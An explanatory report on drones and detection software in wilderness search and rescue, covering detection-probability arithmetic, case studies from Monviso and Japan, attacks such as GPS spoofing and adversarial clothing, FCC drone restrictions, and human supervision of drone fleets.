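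An operational profile describes how often a system will meet each kind of situation in real use. Reliability engineers use it to weight their tests, because a failure rate means little without the mix of situations behind it. For a detector the calculation is

D = Σ wᵢdᵢ

where wᵢ is the share of missing people in situation i and dᵢ is the chance of detecting them there.

The detector in the earlier hillside example finds 95% of people on open grass and 35% of people in the trees. Its average of 80% is correct only if three quarters of the people are on grass. If three quarters of the people who go missing in that district are in the trees, the average is 50%.

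Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023), led from the University of Liverpool, developed this idea for trained classifiers in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, with simulated underwater vehicles among their case studies. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate how often the vehicle will meet each cell and how often the classifier will fail there. They then multiply the two estimates for each cell and add up the results. The method makes an assessor's assumptions visible, but it needs a good estimate of how often the vehicle will meet each cell. That estimate is hard to obtain for camera images, which vary in a huge number of ways.

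As a search goes on, the proportion of unfound people in each type of terrain changes. If three quarters of the people start on grass, the first pass finds nearly everyone there, and 81% of those it misses are in the trees. A second pass then finds only about 46% of those who remain, even if the chance of detection in each place is the same as before. A detection rate from an easy trial therefore applies less well as the search continues.

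Records of past incidents can give a first estimate of the weights. They should include people whom searchers found late, or by accident after closing the area, because those people were in the places that are hardest to see. A profile based only on quick finds would overstate the detector's performance.

### A claim that a commander could use

A usable performance claim has to include who the targets were and what they were doing, the terrain and vegetation, the camera and its height, the light and weather, the number of people tested, and the number missed. Without the number missed, readers can't tell whether a reported figure is recall or the probability of detection.

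An invented example shows the level of detail. On six overcast days in October, testers placed 120 adult volunteers at random positions in a beech wood in leaf, where they lay still in dark clothing. The drone passed over each volunteer once, 55 metres above the wood. It reported 78 and missed 42, of whom 30 did not appear in any image.

The recall is 78 out of the 90 who were visible, or 87%. The probability of detection is 78 out of 120, or 65%, with a 95% interval from about 56% to 74%, which would be wider if results from the same day resemble each other. A cautious planner would use 56%. If the prior chance that the person is in that wood is 60%, it falls to 40% after one pass that finds nobody. A commander who used the recall figure instead would calculate 17%.

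## The Monviso search: software that flags images and people who check them

On Saturday 14 September 2024, Nicola Ivaldo, a 64-year-old surgeon and experienced climber, left his car below Monviso, a 3,841-metre peak in the Italian Alps, and set off alone without telling anyone his route. The alarm came on Monday, when he missed his appointments. Rescuers searched with helicopters, drones, dogs and a device that detects mobile phone signals, according to Il Piccolo's *Ricerca senza esito del dottor Nicola Ivaldo, disperso in Val Varaita* (2024). On 17 September there were already 40 centimetres of snow at 2,200 metres. Il Piccolo reported a month later that the best clue was a last phone signal from an estimated height of 3,300 metres. Rescuers had given up the search by 9 October.

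The search resumed on 29 July 2025, when most of the snow had melted. Two pilots from Italy's mountain and cave rescue corps, the CNSAS, flew two drones over 183 hectares of the north face and took about 2,600 photographs in five hours. Software went through the photographs in one afternoon and picked out a cluster of red pixels, according to ExplorersWeb's *AI Solves the Mystery of Missing Italian Climber*. Rain and fog delayed a closer look. One of the pilots, Saverio Isola, recalls in NDTV's *Hiker Missing For Nearly A Year Found After AI Spots His Helmet* that they then got up at 4 a.m. to fly a drone to the spot. The red pixels were Ivaldo's helmet, still on his head. He lay face down in a steep gully at about 3,150 metres.

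### One automated stage

The software's only job in this search was to analyse the photographs. People chose the area, operated the drones and judged the results. To choose the area, Isola's team collected information from the earlier missions and studied the paths that might have attracted Ivaldo, according to Infobae's *Desapareció en los Alpes italianos y fue hallado casi un año después* (2026), which draws on the BBC's reporting. The software returned dozens of alerts, some of them for plastic litter or unusual stones, and the rescuers cut these to three, according to El Litoral's *Como un píxel rojo en la nieve*. They favoured places where an experienced climber was likely to have gone.

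Drones flew over Monviso in September 2024 and found nothing. The July search used the software, but there was also less snow to hide a body, so its success doesn't show how much the software added. One way to find out would be to give the July photographs to volunteers who don't know where the helmet is, and record how many find it and how long they take. *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS*, by Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues, compares people with an algorithm at this kind of task and describes reading images by eye as long, tiresome and prone to error.

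### Odd colours and human shapes

The Monviso software looked for colours and textures that did not fit their surroundings. A trained person detector, like the one at Mount Učka, looks for shapes that resemble the people in its training pictures. In *Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR*, Manzini and Murphy (2023) ran a tool of each kind on drone images from the search for Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old American hiker who disappeared in Japan in April 2023.

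Their colour tool, the RX classifier, measures how unusual each pixel is within its own image:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the pixel's colour, written as three numbers for red, green and blue, μ is the average colour of the image, and Σ describes how much the three numbers vary across the image, separately and together. If colour were a single number, d would be the number of standard deviations between the pixel and the average. Suppose the redness of a scree slope averages 100 with a standard deviation of 10. A helmet with a redness of 180 is eight standard deviations above the average, and the tool flags it. In an autumn beech wood with the same average but a standard deviation of 40, the same helmet is only two standard deviations above the average and does not stand out.

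Manzini and Murphy flagged pixels so unusual that only one in 10,000 would be expected by chance. Even after they shrank the images, each had about a million pixels, so a featureless slope could yield a hundred flagged pixels, and nearly every image contained some. To make the workload manageable, they kept only images with one to four clusters of at least 209 flagged pixels each.

That filter can discard photographs that contain evidence. In a 12-megapixel photograph, 209 of the shrunken pixels correspond to about 2,400 original ones. If each original pixel covers a square centimetre of ground, a cluster must cover about a quarter of a square metre, roughly the size of a jacket, to pass. A helmet 25 centimetres across covers a fifth of that, so these settings would have discarded a photograph like the one that led to Ivaldo. They would also discard a photograph showing five large pieces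 of equipment scattered by a fall.

The person detector was a neural network trained on HERIDAL, a public set of drone photographs with labelled people. It scored 91.5 out of 100 on that set's test images for average precision, a measure that reflects both missed people and false alarms, matching the best published result. In the images from Japan, it routinely failed to recognise members of the search team.

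| | Colour-anomaly tool | Trained person detector |
|---|---|---|
| What it flags | Colours that are rare in that image | Shapes like the people in its training pictures |
| Images flagged, out of 18,759 | 5,234 (28%) | 1,377 (7%) |
| Typical false alarms | Litter, unusual stones | Branches, rocks, bushes |
| Likely misses | Drab or muddy clothing, small objects, colourful backgrounds | People lying down or partly hidden, equipment without a person |

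People reviewed every flagged image. They forwarded none from the colour tool and four from the detector and an earlier version of it combined. None of those four appeared to show a person.

Manzini and Murphy trace many of the detector's problems to the training pictures. People in the public data sets often wear bright, clean clothes and stand in the open, and some hold drone controllers, whereas lost people tend to be muddy and to seek shelter. The data sets also often leave out rucksacks and loose clothing, or include them as examples of what the detector should ignore.

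In September 2024 a fisherman found Wu-Murad's rucksack and one shoe by a stream, on a different trail from the one her family had believed she was walking, according to CBS News' *Connecticut woman's remains found over 2 years after she went missing*. Northwest Asian Weekly's *Search for missing hiker ends as remains are identified in Japan* (2025) reports that a member of the original search team found her remains in the same area the following April. No software could have found her in the images if the drones never photographed that stream, and even if they did, a detector trained to ignore rucksacks may have missed the best clue.

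Ivaldo was dressed in black and partly covered by snow, so he would have been hard for a person detector to find. The colour tool found him because of his helmet. Rescuers who know what a missing person was wearing can use a narrower tool. Scientific American's *Drones Are Doing the Dirty, Dangerous Work of Search and Rescue* describes Loc8, which looks for a chosen colour, such as the orange of a climber's jacket, and works only if the climber is still wearing it.

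### Fifty-two flags and 2,548 unopened photographs

Suppose software scans 2,600 photographs and raises one false flag for every 50. One person spending two minutes on each of the 52 flags could check them all in under two hours. At the rates in the Wu-Murad search, the person detector would have raised about 190 flags on the same photographs, and the colour tool about 725.

Suppose the software misses 30% of the targets visible in the photographs, and the missing person appears in only one photograph. There is then a 30% chance that this photograph is among the roughly 2,548 that nobody opens, so the chance of finding the person can't exceed 70%, however carefully people check the flags. If reviewers recognise 95% of the true targets among the flags, the chance falls to about 67%. The rescuers at Monviso took a similar risk when they cut dozens of alerts to three, partly by judging where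 a good climber would go, because a climber who had lost his way might have been at one of the places they set aside.

Opening a random sample of the unflagged photographs as well adds little to the chance of finding one person. Opening 300 of the 2,548 gives a 12% chance of including the right photograph, which raises the total chance from 70% to 73.5%. The sample also cannot rule out a person in the rest. If none of the 300 contains a person, the rule of three shows only that fewer than about 1% of the pile does, or about 25 photographs.

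Starting with the photographs of the most likely ground is better. If the most probable tenth of the area holds half the probability, then reading all 260 photographs of it, flagged or not, recovers up to half of the misses and raises the total to as much as 85%. Rescuers can also lower the threshold so that the software flags more. If it flagged one photograph in ten, three people could still check all 260 flagged photographs in about three hours. At Monviso, false flags took little effort to rule out because a drone could inspect the spot before anyone climbed to it, which is a good reason to accept many more of them.

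None of this reveals the software's miss rate on the day, and a search for one person has too few targets to measure it. But the searchers can serve as test targets. If the drones photograph 20 searchers in known positions and the software flags 12, its recall for people like them is about 60%, with a 95% interval from 36% to 81%. That estimate is imprecise and probably too high for a missing person, because searchers are upright and brightly dressed. Even so, such a test would have shown a commander in Japan that the detector was failing.

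### What one find can prove

The Monviso search shows that software of this kind can find a small red object on bare rock and snow, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the software succeeds. Even if this had been the first search to use the software, one success in one attempt would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above 5%.

In practice, the evidence from a single find is weaker still, because successful searches are the ones that make the news. If a tool finds the missing person 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 searches is 99.4%. A tool that works 90% of the time would also be practically certain to produce one, so readers can learn almost nothing from a single reported find about which tool the rescuers have.

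Other reported finds have the same limitation. *First Successful Rescue of a Lost Person Using the Human Detection System* describes a search in Poland on 29 June 2021 for a 65-year-old man with Alzheimer's disease who had been outdoors for more than 24 hours. Rescuers ran the SARUAV program on 782 drone photographs, alongside several kinds of ground search, and found him alive. The next day the PBU Programme, an EU scheme that had paid for the drone, announced that the algorithm had "unerringly" selected the right photograph, but one search cannot show that an algorithm is unerring. Niedzielski, Jurecka and three colleagues wrote the paper. Three of the five list the company SARUAV as an affiliation, and the other two belong to mountain rescue services. The makers of a product have little incentive to write up searches in which it found nobody, though that is no reason to doubt this rescue.

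The Civil Protection Knowledge Network (2026) adds a case from the Greek island of Skiathos, where control-room staff used thermal images to locate two tourists trapped on a cliff in November 2025. Manzini and Murphy cite an online map kept by DJI, a drone manufacturer, for the claim that drones have helped to rescue hundreds of people, but the map records only rescues and leaves out failed searches.

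Logs of AI failures do not fill the gap either, because they cannot include a miss that nobody has discovered. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards lists the Monviso find, which was a success, under the heading *AI-Assisted Drone Search Locates Missing Mountaineer in Italian Alps* (2026).

Manzini and Murphy's paper is the most useful record of the group, although their search failed. They published it while Wu-Murad was still missing, and it gives the number of images, the number of flags and the outcome of the review. They also released the images and mapped those that had coordinates. Since searchers now know where she died, somebody could check whether any image covers that place and, if so, whether either tool flagged it. Rescue services could collect such evidence routinely by opening an entry for every search that uses the software, before anyone knows the result, and updating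 it if the person is found later. A few dozen complete entries would give a better estimate of the detection rate than a collection of selected successes, however large.

### The case for using it now

The CNSAS wants to expand its use of the software without waiting for such a log, and it has good reasons. Symons, in *The future of mountain rescue*, describes the north face as far too dangerous to explore on foot. ExplorersWeb estimates that checking the photographs without the software would take weeks or months. That is believable for a small team, since one person spending five minutes on each of 2,600 photographs would need 27 working days. Italian rescuers are also training more pilots. Twelve qualified shortly before Giornale di Brescia's *Invece di due ore, dieci minuti* appeared in November 2026, and the article lists lower risk to ground teams and locating people faster among the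 benefits.

This argument holds even without a known miss rate, because a tool that finds even a third of visible targets is better than leaving the photographs unexamined. But it depends on how rescuers treat an empty result. They can check a flag with a short flight, and if it is right, they have found the person. A lack of flags should hardly change where they look until somebody has measured how often the software misses targets.

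The stakes were also unusually low at Monviso, since nobody expected to find Ivaldo alive after ten months. When a casualty may survive only one more night, missing a photograph that shows them can be fatal, and so can spending hours checking photographs with nobody in them.

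## Attacks on a search: false positions, deceived detectors and untrusted hardware

Nobody at Monviso was trying to mislead the searchers, and most trials of search drones use volunteers who have no reason to avoid detection. A detection rate measured in such a trial may not hold when someone deliberately creates the conditions in which the system fails.

### Who might interfere, and what they could achieve

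Most missing people want rescuers to find them, but fugitives have a reason to deceive a drone, and kidnappers want to keep their captives hidden. Other attackers may care little about the missing person, and some interference has nothing to do with the search.

| Source of interference | Motive | Likely effect on the search |
|---|---|---|
| Fugitive or kidnapper | To keep someone hidden | The detector misses the person, or intercepted video reveals where the drone is looking |
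| Hostile state during a disaster | To disrupt the rescue | Lost drones, false casualty positions, altered search maps |
| Prankster | Amusement or attention | A lost drone, a false alarm, leaked pictures of a casualty |
| Jammer aimed at someone else | None towards the search | The drone loses satellite navigation or its radio link |

Losing a drone is often the least harmful of these effects, because the operators know about it and can send another. Suppose three drones each search a third of an area, with a 90% chance of detecting a person in their own third. If one crashes before it starts, the overall probability of detection falls to 60%, and the map shows a gap. If an attacker instead makes that drone photograph ground outside the area while logging its assigned third, the probability is still 60%, but the map shows 90%.

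Soikkeli and Lupu, in *Cyber-attack impacts on multi-UAV missions*, argue that planners cannot judge the effects of an attack by intuition alone. They model how an attack would unfold and how much of the mission would survive, to support decisions during planning or in flight. For a search, the model should give the remaining probability of detection as well as the number of drones still flying.

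### Three drones with security monitors

*Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes a search system that monitors itself for faults and attacks. The system comes from SESAME, an EU-funded project on dependable teams of robots. It has three DJI Matrice 300 drones, each with cameras and a small onboard computer. Software on the ground plans their routes, stores their positions and shows the operators live video and possible sightings of people.

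The programs exchange data through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework in which one program publishes messages and others read them. This makes it easy to connect several drones, but Nikolaou and colleagues warn that an intruder could read the messages, alter them in transit or insert false ones.

They combine several runtime monitors:

| Monitor | What it checks |
|---|---|
| SafeDrones | The condition of the battery, processor and rotors, from which it estimates the probability of failure |
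| SafeML | How far recent camera images differ from the detector's training images |
| DeepKnowledge | The activity of units inside the detector, as a sign of how reliable its output is |
| SINADRA | The risk that the drone has missed someone when detection is uncertain |
| Security EDDI | Suspicious network traffic that matches a known path of attack |

SINADRA is unusual because it addresses missed people. When detection is uncertain, the drone scans the area again if the risk is high and moves on if the risk is low. Like other monitors, SINADRA cannot catch mistakes that the detector makes with high confidence.

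The security monitor uses attack trees, in which the root is an attacker's goal, such as diverting a drone, and the branches are the steps that could lead to it. One program inspects network traffic and raises alerts, and another matches the alerts to steps in the tree to track how close the attacker is to the goal. The monitor can recognise only attacks that someone has put in a tree. It also can't detect a false satellite signal directly, because the signal arrives through the navigation antenna and may produce no suspicious network traffic. Nikolaou and colleagues note that the design can accept other sensors to detect physical attacks.

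Conditional safety certificates, called ConSerts, determine how a drone responds to the monitors' results. Each certificate gives a guarantee that holds only while certain conditions are met. For example, a drone with trustworthy satellite positions may be able to guarantee navigation to within 0.5 metres. If the security monitor reports an attack, the drone falls back on a weaker guarantee of 0.75 metres with help from neighbouring drones, or 1 metre using its camera. Depending on what it can still guarantee, it continues, holds its position, returns to base or makes an emergency landing. A program for the whole mission then gives any tasks the drone leaves unfinished to the other drones, if they can take them.

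### What the tests measured

Nikolaou and colleagues report three results from simulations and field flights. In the first, one drone's battery overheats after 250 seconds and its charge drops from 80% to 40%. Without the SESAME software, the drone returns at once for a new battery, which takes an estimated 60 seconds. With the software, it keeps flying until the estimated probability of failure reaches 0.9, at around 510 seconds, just as the mission ends. They report that the software raises availability from 80% to about 91%.

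That gain depends on a very high tolerance for risk. A drone that is 90% likely to fail should not fly over searchers or a casualty. A rescue service would need a much lower limit. The drone might then have to land before finishing, and some or all of the gain would disappear.

The second result is that search "accuracy" rose to 99.8% after the drone descended. It descended because the monitors' uncertainty about detection had exceeded a limit of 90%, and the uncertainty then fell to about 75%. Descending for a better view is sensible, but the paper does not define accuracy or give the number of people missed. If two images in 1,000 contain a person, a detector that never reports anyone still classifies 99.8% of the images correctly.

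Nikolaou and colleagues report a third result, in which false ROS messages sent a drone off its mapping route. The security monitor detected the messages "immediately", and the drone landed safely without satellite navigation, guided by another drone. This shows that the parts can work together. But they give no detection rate for repeated attacks and no false alarm rate for ordinary flights, and each false alarm could ground a drone and leave an area unsearched. The attack also took place inside the software, so the test provides no evidence that the system would detect false radio signals from an external transmitter.

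The method for guiding the drone down would be useful in either case. Nearby drones find the affected drone in their camera images and estimate its distance. Each nearby drone combines this with its own position to calculate where the affected drone is. If the same attack has falsified the nearby drone's position, the result will be wrong too.

### How a drone can notice a false position

Jamming is relatively easy to notice because the receiver stops producing a position. Spoofing leaves the receiver with a position that looks normal, so to detect it the drone has to compare that position with data the attacker doesn't control.

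Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, are the usual starting point. Software uses their measurements to calculate how far the drone has moved since its last trusted position. This needs no outside signal, but errors build up quickly. A constant error b in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½bt² after t seconds. If b is 0.01 m/s², the position error is half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

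Suppose that satellite positions are normally accurate to 3 metres. The drone should then raise an alarm when the satellite and inertial positions differ by more than

3 + 0.005t²

metres. An attacker begins to shift the satellite position sideways by half a metre every second. If the inertial estimate happens to be exact, the comparison looks like this:

| Time since last trusted position | Gap between the two positions | Largest gap without an attack | Alarm? |
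|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2.5 m | 3.1 m | No |
| 10 s | 5.0 m | 3.5 m | Yes |
| 20 s | 10.0 m | 5.0 m | Yes |

The alarm sounds after about 6.4 seconds, when the reported position is 3.2 metres off. At 0.2 metres per second, however, the gap would be only 12 metres after a minute, against a limit of 21 metres, and the alarm would never sound. After ten minutes the reported position would be 120 metres off. Navigation software also often uses satellite positions to correct its inertial estimate, so a slow false drift can shift that estimate in the same direction.

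A better check for slow drift needs a reference whose error doesn't grow. If the drone can find its position to within 5 metres by matching landmarks in its camera image to a map, the slow drift exceeds the combined 8-metre limit after 40 seconds. Inalhan, in *Securing the Control and Navigation Surfaces*, proposes combining cameras with inertial sensors to detect attacks and to keep the aircraft safe once satellite navigation has failed. The camera is least helpful over unbroken snow or forest and in fog or darkness, all of which are common on searches.

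Drones can also check their positions against one another. If two drones report positions 260 metres apart but measure the distance between them as 200 metres, at least one position is wrong, and measurements from a third drone may show which. A simple spoofing transmitter tends to give every receiver in range nearly the same false position, so the drones would appear almost on top of one another on the map while their cameras showed them far apart.

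Landing the drone protects people nearby, but it doesn't correct the search map. The drones at Mount Učka photographed a strip at most 70 metres wide. With a sideways error of 120 metres, the software would mark a strip the camera had never covered as searched and leave the photographed one unmarked. The drift begins before the alarm, so the software should unmark all ground logged since an independent reference last confirmed the drone's position. At 10 metres per second, a drone photographing a 70-metre strip covers up to 8.4 hectares in two minutes, so frequent position checks leave less ground to search again. Nikolaou and colleagues describe the landing but not a correction to the map.

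A false position also matters when the drone finds a casualty. If the position is off by 120 metres, the drone may send rescuers to the wrong side of a ravine. Before they set out, an operator can check the location by comparing the photograph with a map or sending a second drone to the reported spot.

### Clothing and patterns that deceive detectors

An attacker can also change what is in the camera's view without tampering with the drone. An adversarial pattern makes a trained detector miss something that a person would usually recognise. Researchers find such patterns by optimising them against a detector, then make physical versions to test whether they still work.

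Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, tested adversarial clothing, which changes how the wearer's heat appears to a thermal camera. Eight volunteers wore this clothing, clothing with a random heat pattern, or ordinary clothes. In outdoor images taken from 3 to 7 metres away, the detector missed 77% of people in the adversarial clothing, 23% of those in the random pattern and 8% of those in ordinary clothes. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports that an older detector missed 93% of people wearing another thermal pattern at distances of 4.8 to 8.4 metres.

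The clothing in Zhu and colleagues' tests worked about equally well in sunshine, cloud and fog, where the detector missed 78%, 76% and 75% of wearers. On a hillside it missed 77%. The clothing worked less well when volunteers crossed their arms, and heat above about 30°C could also weaken its effect. The effect also dropped quickly beyond 8 metres, and a search drone usually flies much higher than that.

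Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patterns at more realistic distances, but on vehicles rather than people. They filmed one site from a height of about 40 metres and another from a drone at about 60. When they inserted the patterns digitally around a vehicle, the detector's confidence fell by 79% to 86%. In two tests of printed versions, it fell by about 57% and 25%. Roof patterns lost less of their effect when printed. From the drone, a printed roof pattern reduced confidence by 79% in one test in the shade, but by 49% and 25% in two tests in the sun. A detector can still report a vehicle at lower confidence, so these figures are not miss rates.

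A vehicle's roof also has room for a much larger pattern than a person does. The printed sheets on the vehicles were about 119 by 84 centimetres, whereas a standing person seen from directly above shows little more than a head and shoulders. Even in the sharper images from Mount Učka, the head and shoulders were only a few dozen pixels across, which leaves little fine detail for the detector to respond to.

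*VFACamou* (2026) comes closest to the case of a fugitive hiding from a drone. In its physical test, a drone filmed one person in printed clothing, in varying poses and from varying angles and distances. The paper reports strong effects, but only in a graph, and does not state the distances or the weather. It also describes no comparison with the same person in ordinary clothes, so it is hard to separate the effect of the clothing from missed detections that distance would have caused anyway.

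*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) reviews earlier tests on overhead detectors, which had conflicting results. One team found that printed patterns on and around cars still fooled detectors outdoors. Another concluded that such attacks were much harder in practice and that the threat might be lower than earlier work suggested. The evidence supports taking the threat to search drones seriously at close range, such as when a drone descends to inspect a doubtful sighting, but it does not yet show that clothing can reliably hide a person from a drone at normal search height.

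For a lost walker, the weather is a more likely cause of failure than an attack. In Woo and Lee's digital tests, simulated weather lowered the detector's average precision from 56% to 34% even without an attack. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors on two sets of search and rescue images under simulated floods, fires, storms and darkness. It found that robustness varied widely and that, as in a deliberate attack, nothing in the output showed when a detector had missed someone.

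### A code flaw can be patched

If the ground station accepts position messages without checking who sent them, a programmer can require a digital signature on every message, and tests can confirm that the station rejects unsigned ones. As long as the keys stay secret and the signature check has no flaws, the station will reject every forged message, including kinds that nobody has anticipated.

A detector's weakness to a pattern is spread through its weights, so it cannot be patched in one place. A detector retrained on pictures of one pattern may still miss a person wearing another. Keeping the detector secret gives only partial protection. Clothing that Zhu and colleagues designed against one detector also made others miss between about 19% and 50% of wearers, and a version designed against several detectors at once raised this to between 57% and 68%.

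*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports clothing that deceived several detectors combining visible and thermal images, in tests on 5,220 pairs of images from 116 videos. Adding a thermal camera is still a reasonable defence, because a coloured pattern need not affect a thermal image and a second camera helps with ordinary misses. But a safety case should not assume that an attacker can deceive only one camera at a time.

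Some defences try to find and remove suspicious patterns before the detector uses the image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 such defences against 13 attacks on 11 detectors, using 94,000 images. Attacks adapted to a particular defence could often get past it, although some kinds of defence resisted them relatively well. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of physical clothes defeated several defences. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) adds that defences can fail on previously unseen patterns or image noise, and criticises treating attacks and natural noise as separate problems.

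These results limit what testers can conclude from a clean record. If a defence stops all of 300 randomly chosen patterns, the rule of three puts its failure rate below about 1% for patterns chosen in the same way. An attacker doesn't choose at random, and needs only one pattern that works. A safety case should therefore state which attacks the testers tried and whether they knew how the defence worked. It should also include tests by an independent team that knows the defence fully and tries to defeat it. The developers should repeat those tests as new attacks appear.

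A monitor that compares whole images with the training data, as SafeML does, may not detect such clothing either. At 1.3 centimetres per pixel, even a person lying stretched out fills fewer than 5,000 of the 12 million pixels in a photograph, so an adversarial jacket hardly changes the overall image. None of the tests that Nikolaou and colleagues report involved adversarial clothing.

Search commanders can reduce the risk without improving the detector. The remedies for ordinary misses, such as looking through unflagged photographs and sending in a dog team, also help against a fugitive. Commanders should also assume a lower probability of detection for a fugitive. If there is a 60% chance that the fugitive is in a wood, and the chance of detection matches Zhu and colleagues' outdoor results, a search that finds nobody lowers that 60% to 11% for a fugitive in ordinary clothes, but only to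 54% for one wearing the adversarial clothing.

### Foreign-made drones and the US restrictions

Most of these defences assume that the drone's hardware and built-in software can be trusted. In Nikolaou and colleagues' system, commands reach the drones through an app built with DJI's development kit. If the drones' built-in software secretly copied images or altered positions, monitors that run on top of it might not detect this.

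The United States has responded by restricting the sale of foreign-made drones. Devices that transmit by radio generally need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that government bodies have found to pose an unacceptable risk to national security. In December 2025 it added all foreign-made drones and their critical components, so new foreign models cannot be authorised without an exemption. Mondaq's *FCC Covered List Expansions* explains that earlier entries, such as those for Huawei and ZTE, named companies, whereas this one depends on where the equipment was made.

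That still left older models on sale. On 17 July 2026, the FCC proposed to end the import and marketing of previously authorised drones and other equipment from nine companies. Jonathan Rupprecht, a lawyer, stresses in sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026) that this was a proposal and would not stop people from flying drones they already owned.

Four days later, the FCC (2026) proposed a similar ban on foreign-made drones that it classes as "military-grade". A drone would qualify if it had any one of seven features, including thermal imaging, laser scanning (LiDAR) or the ability to fly in a coordinated swarm. Docking stations, from which a drone can take off and recharge without a crew, are also on the list. Import and marketing would have to stop 180 days after publication in the Federal Register. Owners could keep flying the drones they have, and federal agencies could still buy the banned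 models. A county search team or a volunteer mountain rescue group buying a new drone would have to choose a domestic or exempt model.

The FCC has not adopted the thermal-drone proposal as of early December 2026. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the comment period has closed, with more than 3,800 comments submitted. Separate rules on components and design changes took effect on 13 October. Cole (2026) reported on 17 November that the Defense Department opposed requests from the Chinese manufacturers DJI and Autel to reconsider their inclusion in the FCC ban. The next day, Dreid (2026) reported that the FCC had added further exemptions to its drone, router and robotics bans.

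The security case rests on a government determination that foreign-made drones pose risks of "unauthorized surveillance, sensitive data exfiltration, supply chain vulnerabilities", and other threats. These risks matter to search teams, whose drones record casualties, private homes and the positions of police officers. The FCC adds that thermal cameras allow covert surveillance and targeting in darkness, but US-made drones with thermal cameras have this capability too.

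The FCC's notice names no specific flaw in any drone. According to Mondaq, the determination behind the list also cites drug smuggling, flights over military bases and threats to large public events, all harms that an operator could cause with a drone from any country. This doesn't show that the hardware is safe, and the government may hold unpublished evidence. But a rescue service assessing its own drones would learn more from independent tests of what data they send, to whom, and whether they accept only signed updates. The cybersecurity duties in the proposed US drone rule come closer to that approach than a test based on place of manufacture does.

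The main objection is that thermal cameras help save lives. Timm (2026), in *The "Military-Grade" Drone Ban*, calls thermal imaging one of the most effective tools for search and rescue. Timm is a professional drone user writing for a gun magazine, so the article is not evidence from a rescue team. The point is still sound for night searches, when an ordinary camera shows very little. The FCC expects the economic effects to be small and points to growing American production. It invites comments on other public interests, but does not discuss search and rescue in its notice or estimate how many searches would go without a thermal drone.

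The proposal could also remove a defence against spoofing. The FCC lists navigation without satellite signals among the military uses of LiDAR, and a search drone needs the same ability when those signals are spoofed.

Restrictions on design changes can affect security too, because drones still in service need repairs and updates. Existing waivers allow manufacturers to make certain changes to listed drones until 1 January 2029, according to Holland & Knight. If the waivers lapse, owners might still be allowed to fly drones whose manufacturers can no longer fix some faults.

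A team that does switch to another drone should also repeat its detection trials with hidden volunteers before relying on the new drone to report that an area is empty, because a detection rate measured with one thermal camera may not hold for another.

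## People supervising rescue drones: DroneResponse, SAFARI and a mountain-rescue model

Most of the safeguards described so far leave the last step to an operator, who checks a doubtful position, looks at a flagged photograph or orders the drone out of a helicopter's way. Today the same person usually flies the drone as well, as rescue services typically use dedicated operators and manual control (Bialas, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026). As software takes over the steering, the operator becomes a supervisor, and the safety case comes to depend on what that person can notice and do in the time available.

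### Approving, supervising and setting goals

A human in the loop approves each action, while a human on the loop supervises and can intervene. In a third, looser arrangement, a person sets the area and the priorities before take-off, and the software decides everything else.

| Form of control | Information the person needs | Time | Authority | Safe fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The evidence for the proposed action | As long as the drone can safely wait | To refuse or choose another action | The drone holds its position if no answer comes |
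| Supervising | The drone's position, condition and next step, with warnings of trouble | Enough to notice, decide and act before harm occurs | To override the software at any stage of the flight | The drone can avoid an accident without help |
| Setting goals only | How the software has interpreted the goals | Unlimited before take-off, none afterwards | To set the area, priorities and limits | Every response to trouble is automatic |

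One flight can mix all three. A drone might choose its own route, let a supervisor stop it at any time, and need approval before it drops a flotation device. In *Human-Machine Teaming with small Unmanned Aerial Systems in a MAPE-K Environment*, Cleland-Huang, Chambers and colleagues (2024) propose a closer partnership, in which the software also estimates how busy the supervisor is and uses that estimate to decide whether to act alone or ask for help.

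### What happens in eight seconds

Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres per second towards a power line, and the supervisor takes 8 seconds to notice, decide and send a command. The drone travels 15 × 8 = 120 metres in that time. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, it travels another 28 metres and stops about 148 metres from where the supervisor could first have seen the problem. An automatic monitor that reacts in 0.3 seconds would stop it within 33 metres. If a helicopter were approaching head-on at 30 metres per second, the gap between the two aircraft would shrink by 360 metres before the supervisor's command took effect.

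Some of the eight seconds is also lost because the screen lags behind the drone. Cleland-Huang and colleagues warn that people often act on outdated data because of transmission and display delays and their own thinking time. If the map is two seconds old, the drone is 30 metres beyond its displayed position.

Supervisors are therefore poor at preventing short-range collisions, and developers should leave that task to a monitor on the drone. People are more useful for decisions that can wait a few minutes, such as which valley to search next or whether to close an area. The rescuers at Monviso had even more time because they reviewed their photographs after the drones had landed.

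### How many drones one person can supervise

If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every four minutes, one person can serve at most 240 ÷ 30 = 8 drones. Researchers call this limit the fan-out. Reaching it requires a supervisor who has no other tasks, such as answering the radio, and who switches instantly from one drone to the next. If the supervisor needs another 10 seconds to recall what each drone was doing, the limit falls to six.

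Requests also tend to arrive in clusters. For requests that arrive at random and take s seconds each, queueing theory gives an average wait of

W = ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of the supervisor's time that the requests fill. With the original 30 seconds per request, and drones that keep flying at 15 metres per second while they wait, the results are:

| Drones | Share of time filled | Average wait | Distance flown while waiting |
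|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 15 s | 225 m |
| 6 | 75% | 45 s | 675 m |
| 7 | 87.5% | 105 s | 1,575 m |

With eight drones the queue would grow without limit. A team that wants prompt answers should therefore plan for about half the fan-out and move urgent requests to the front of the queue.

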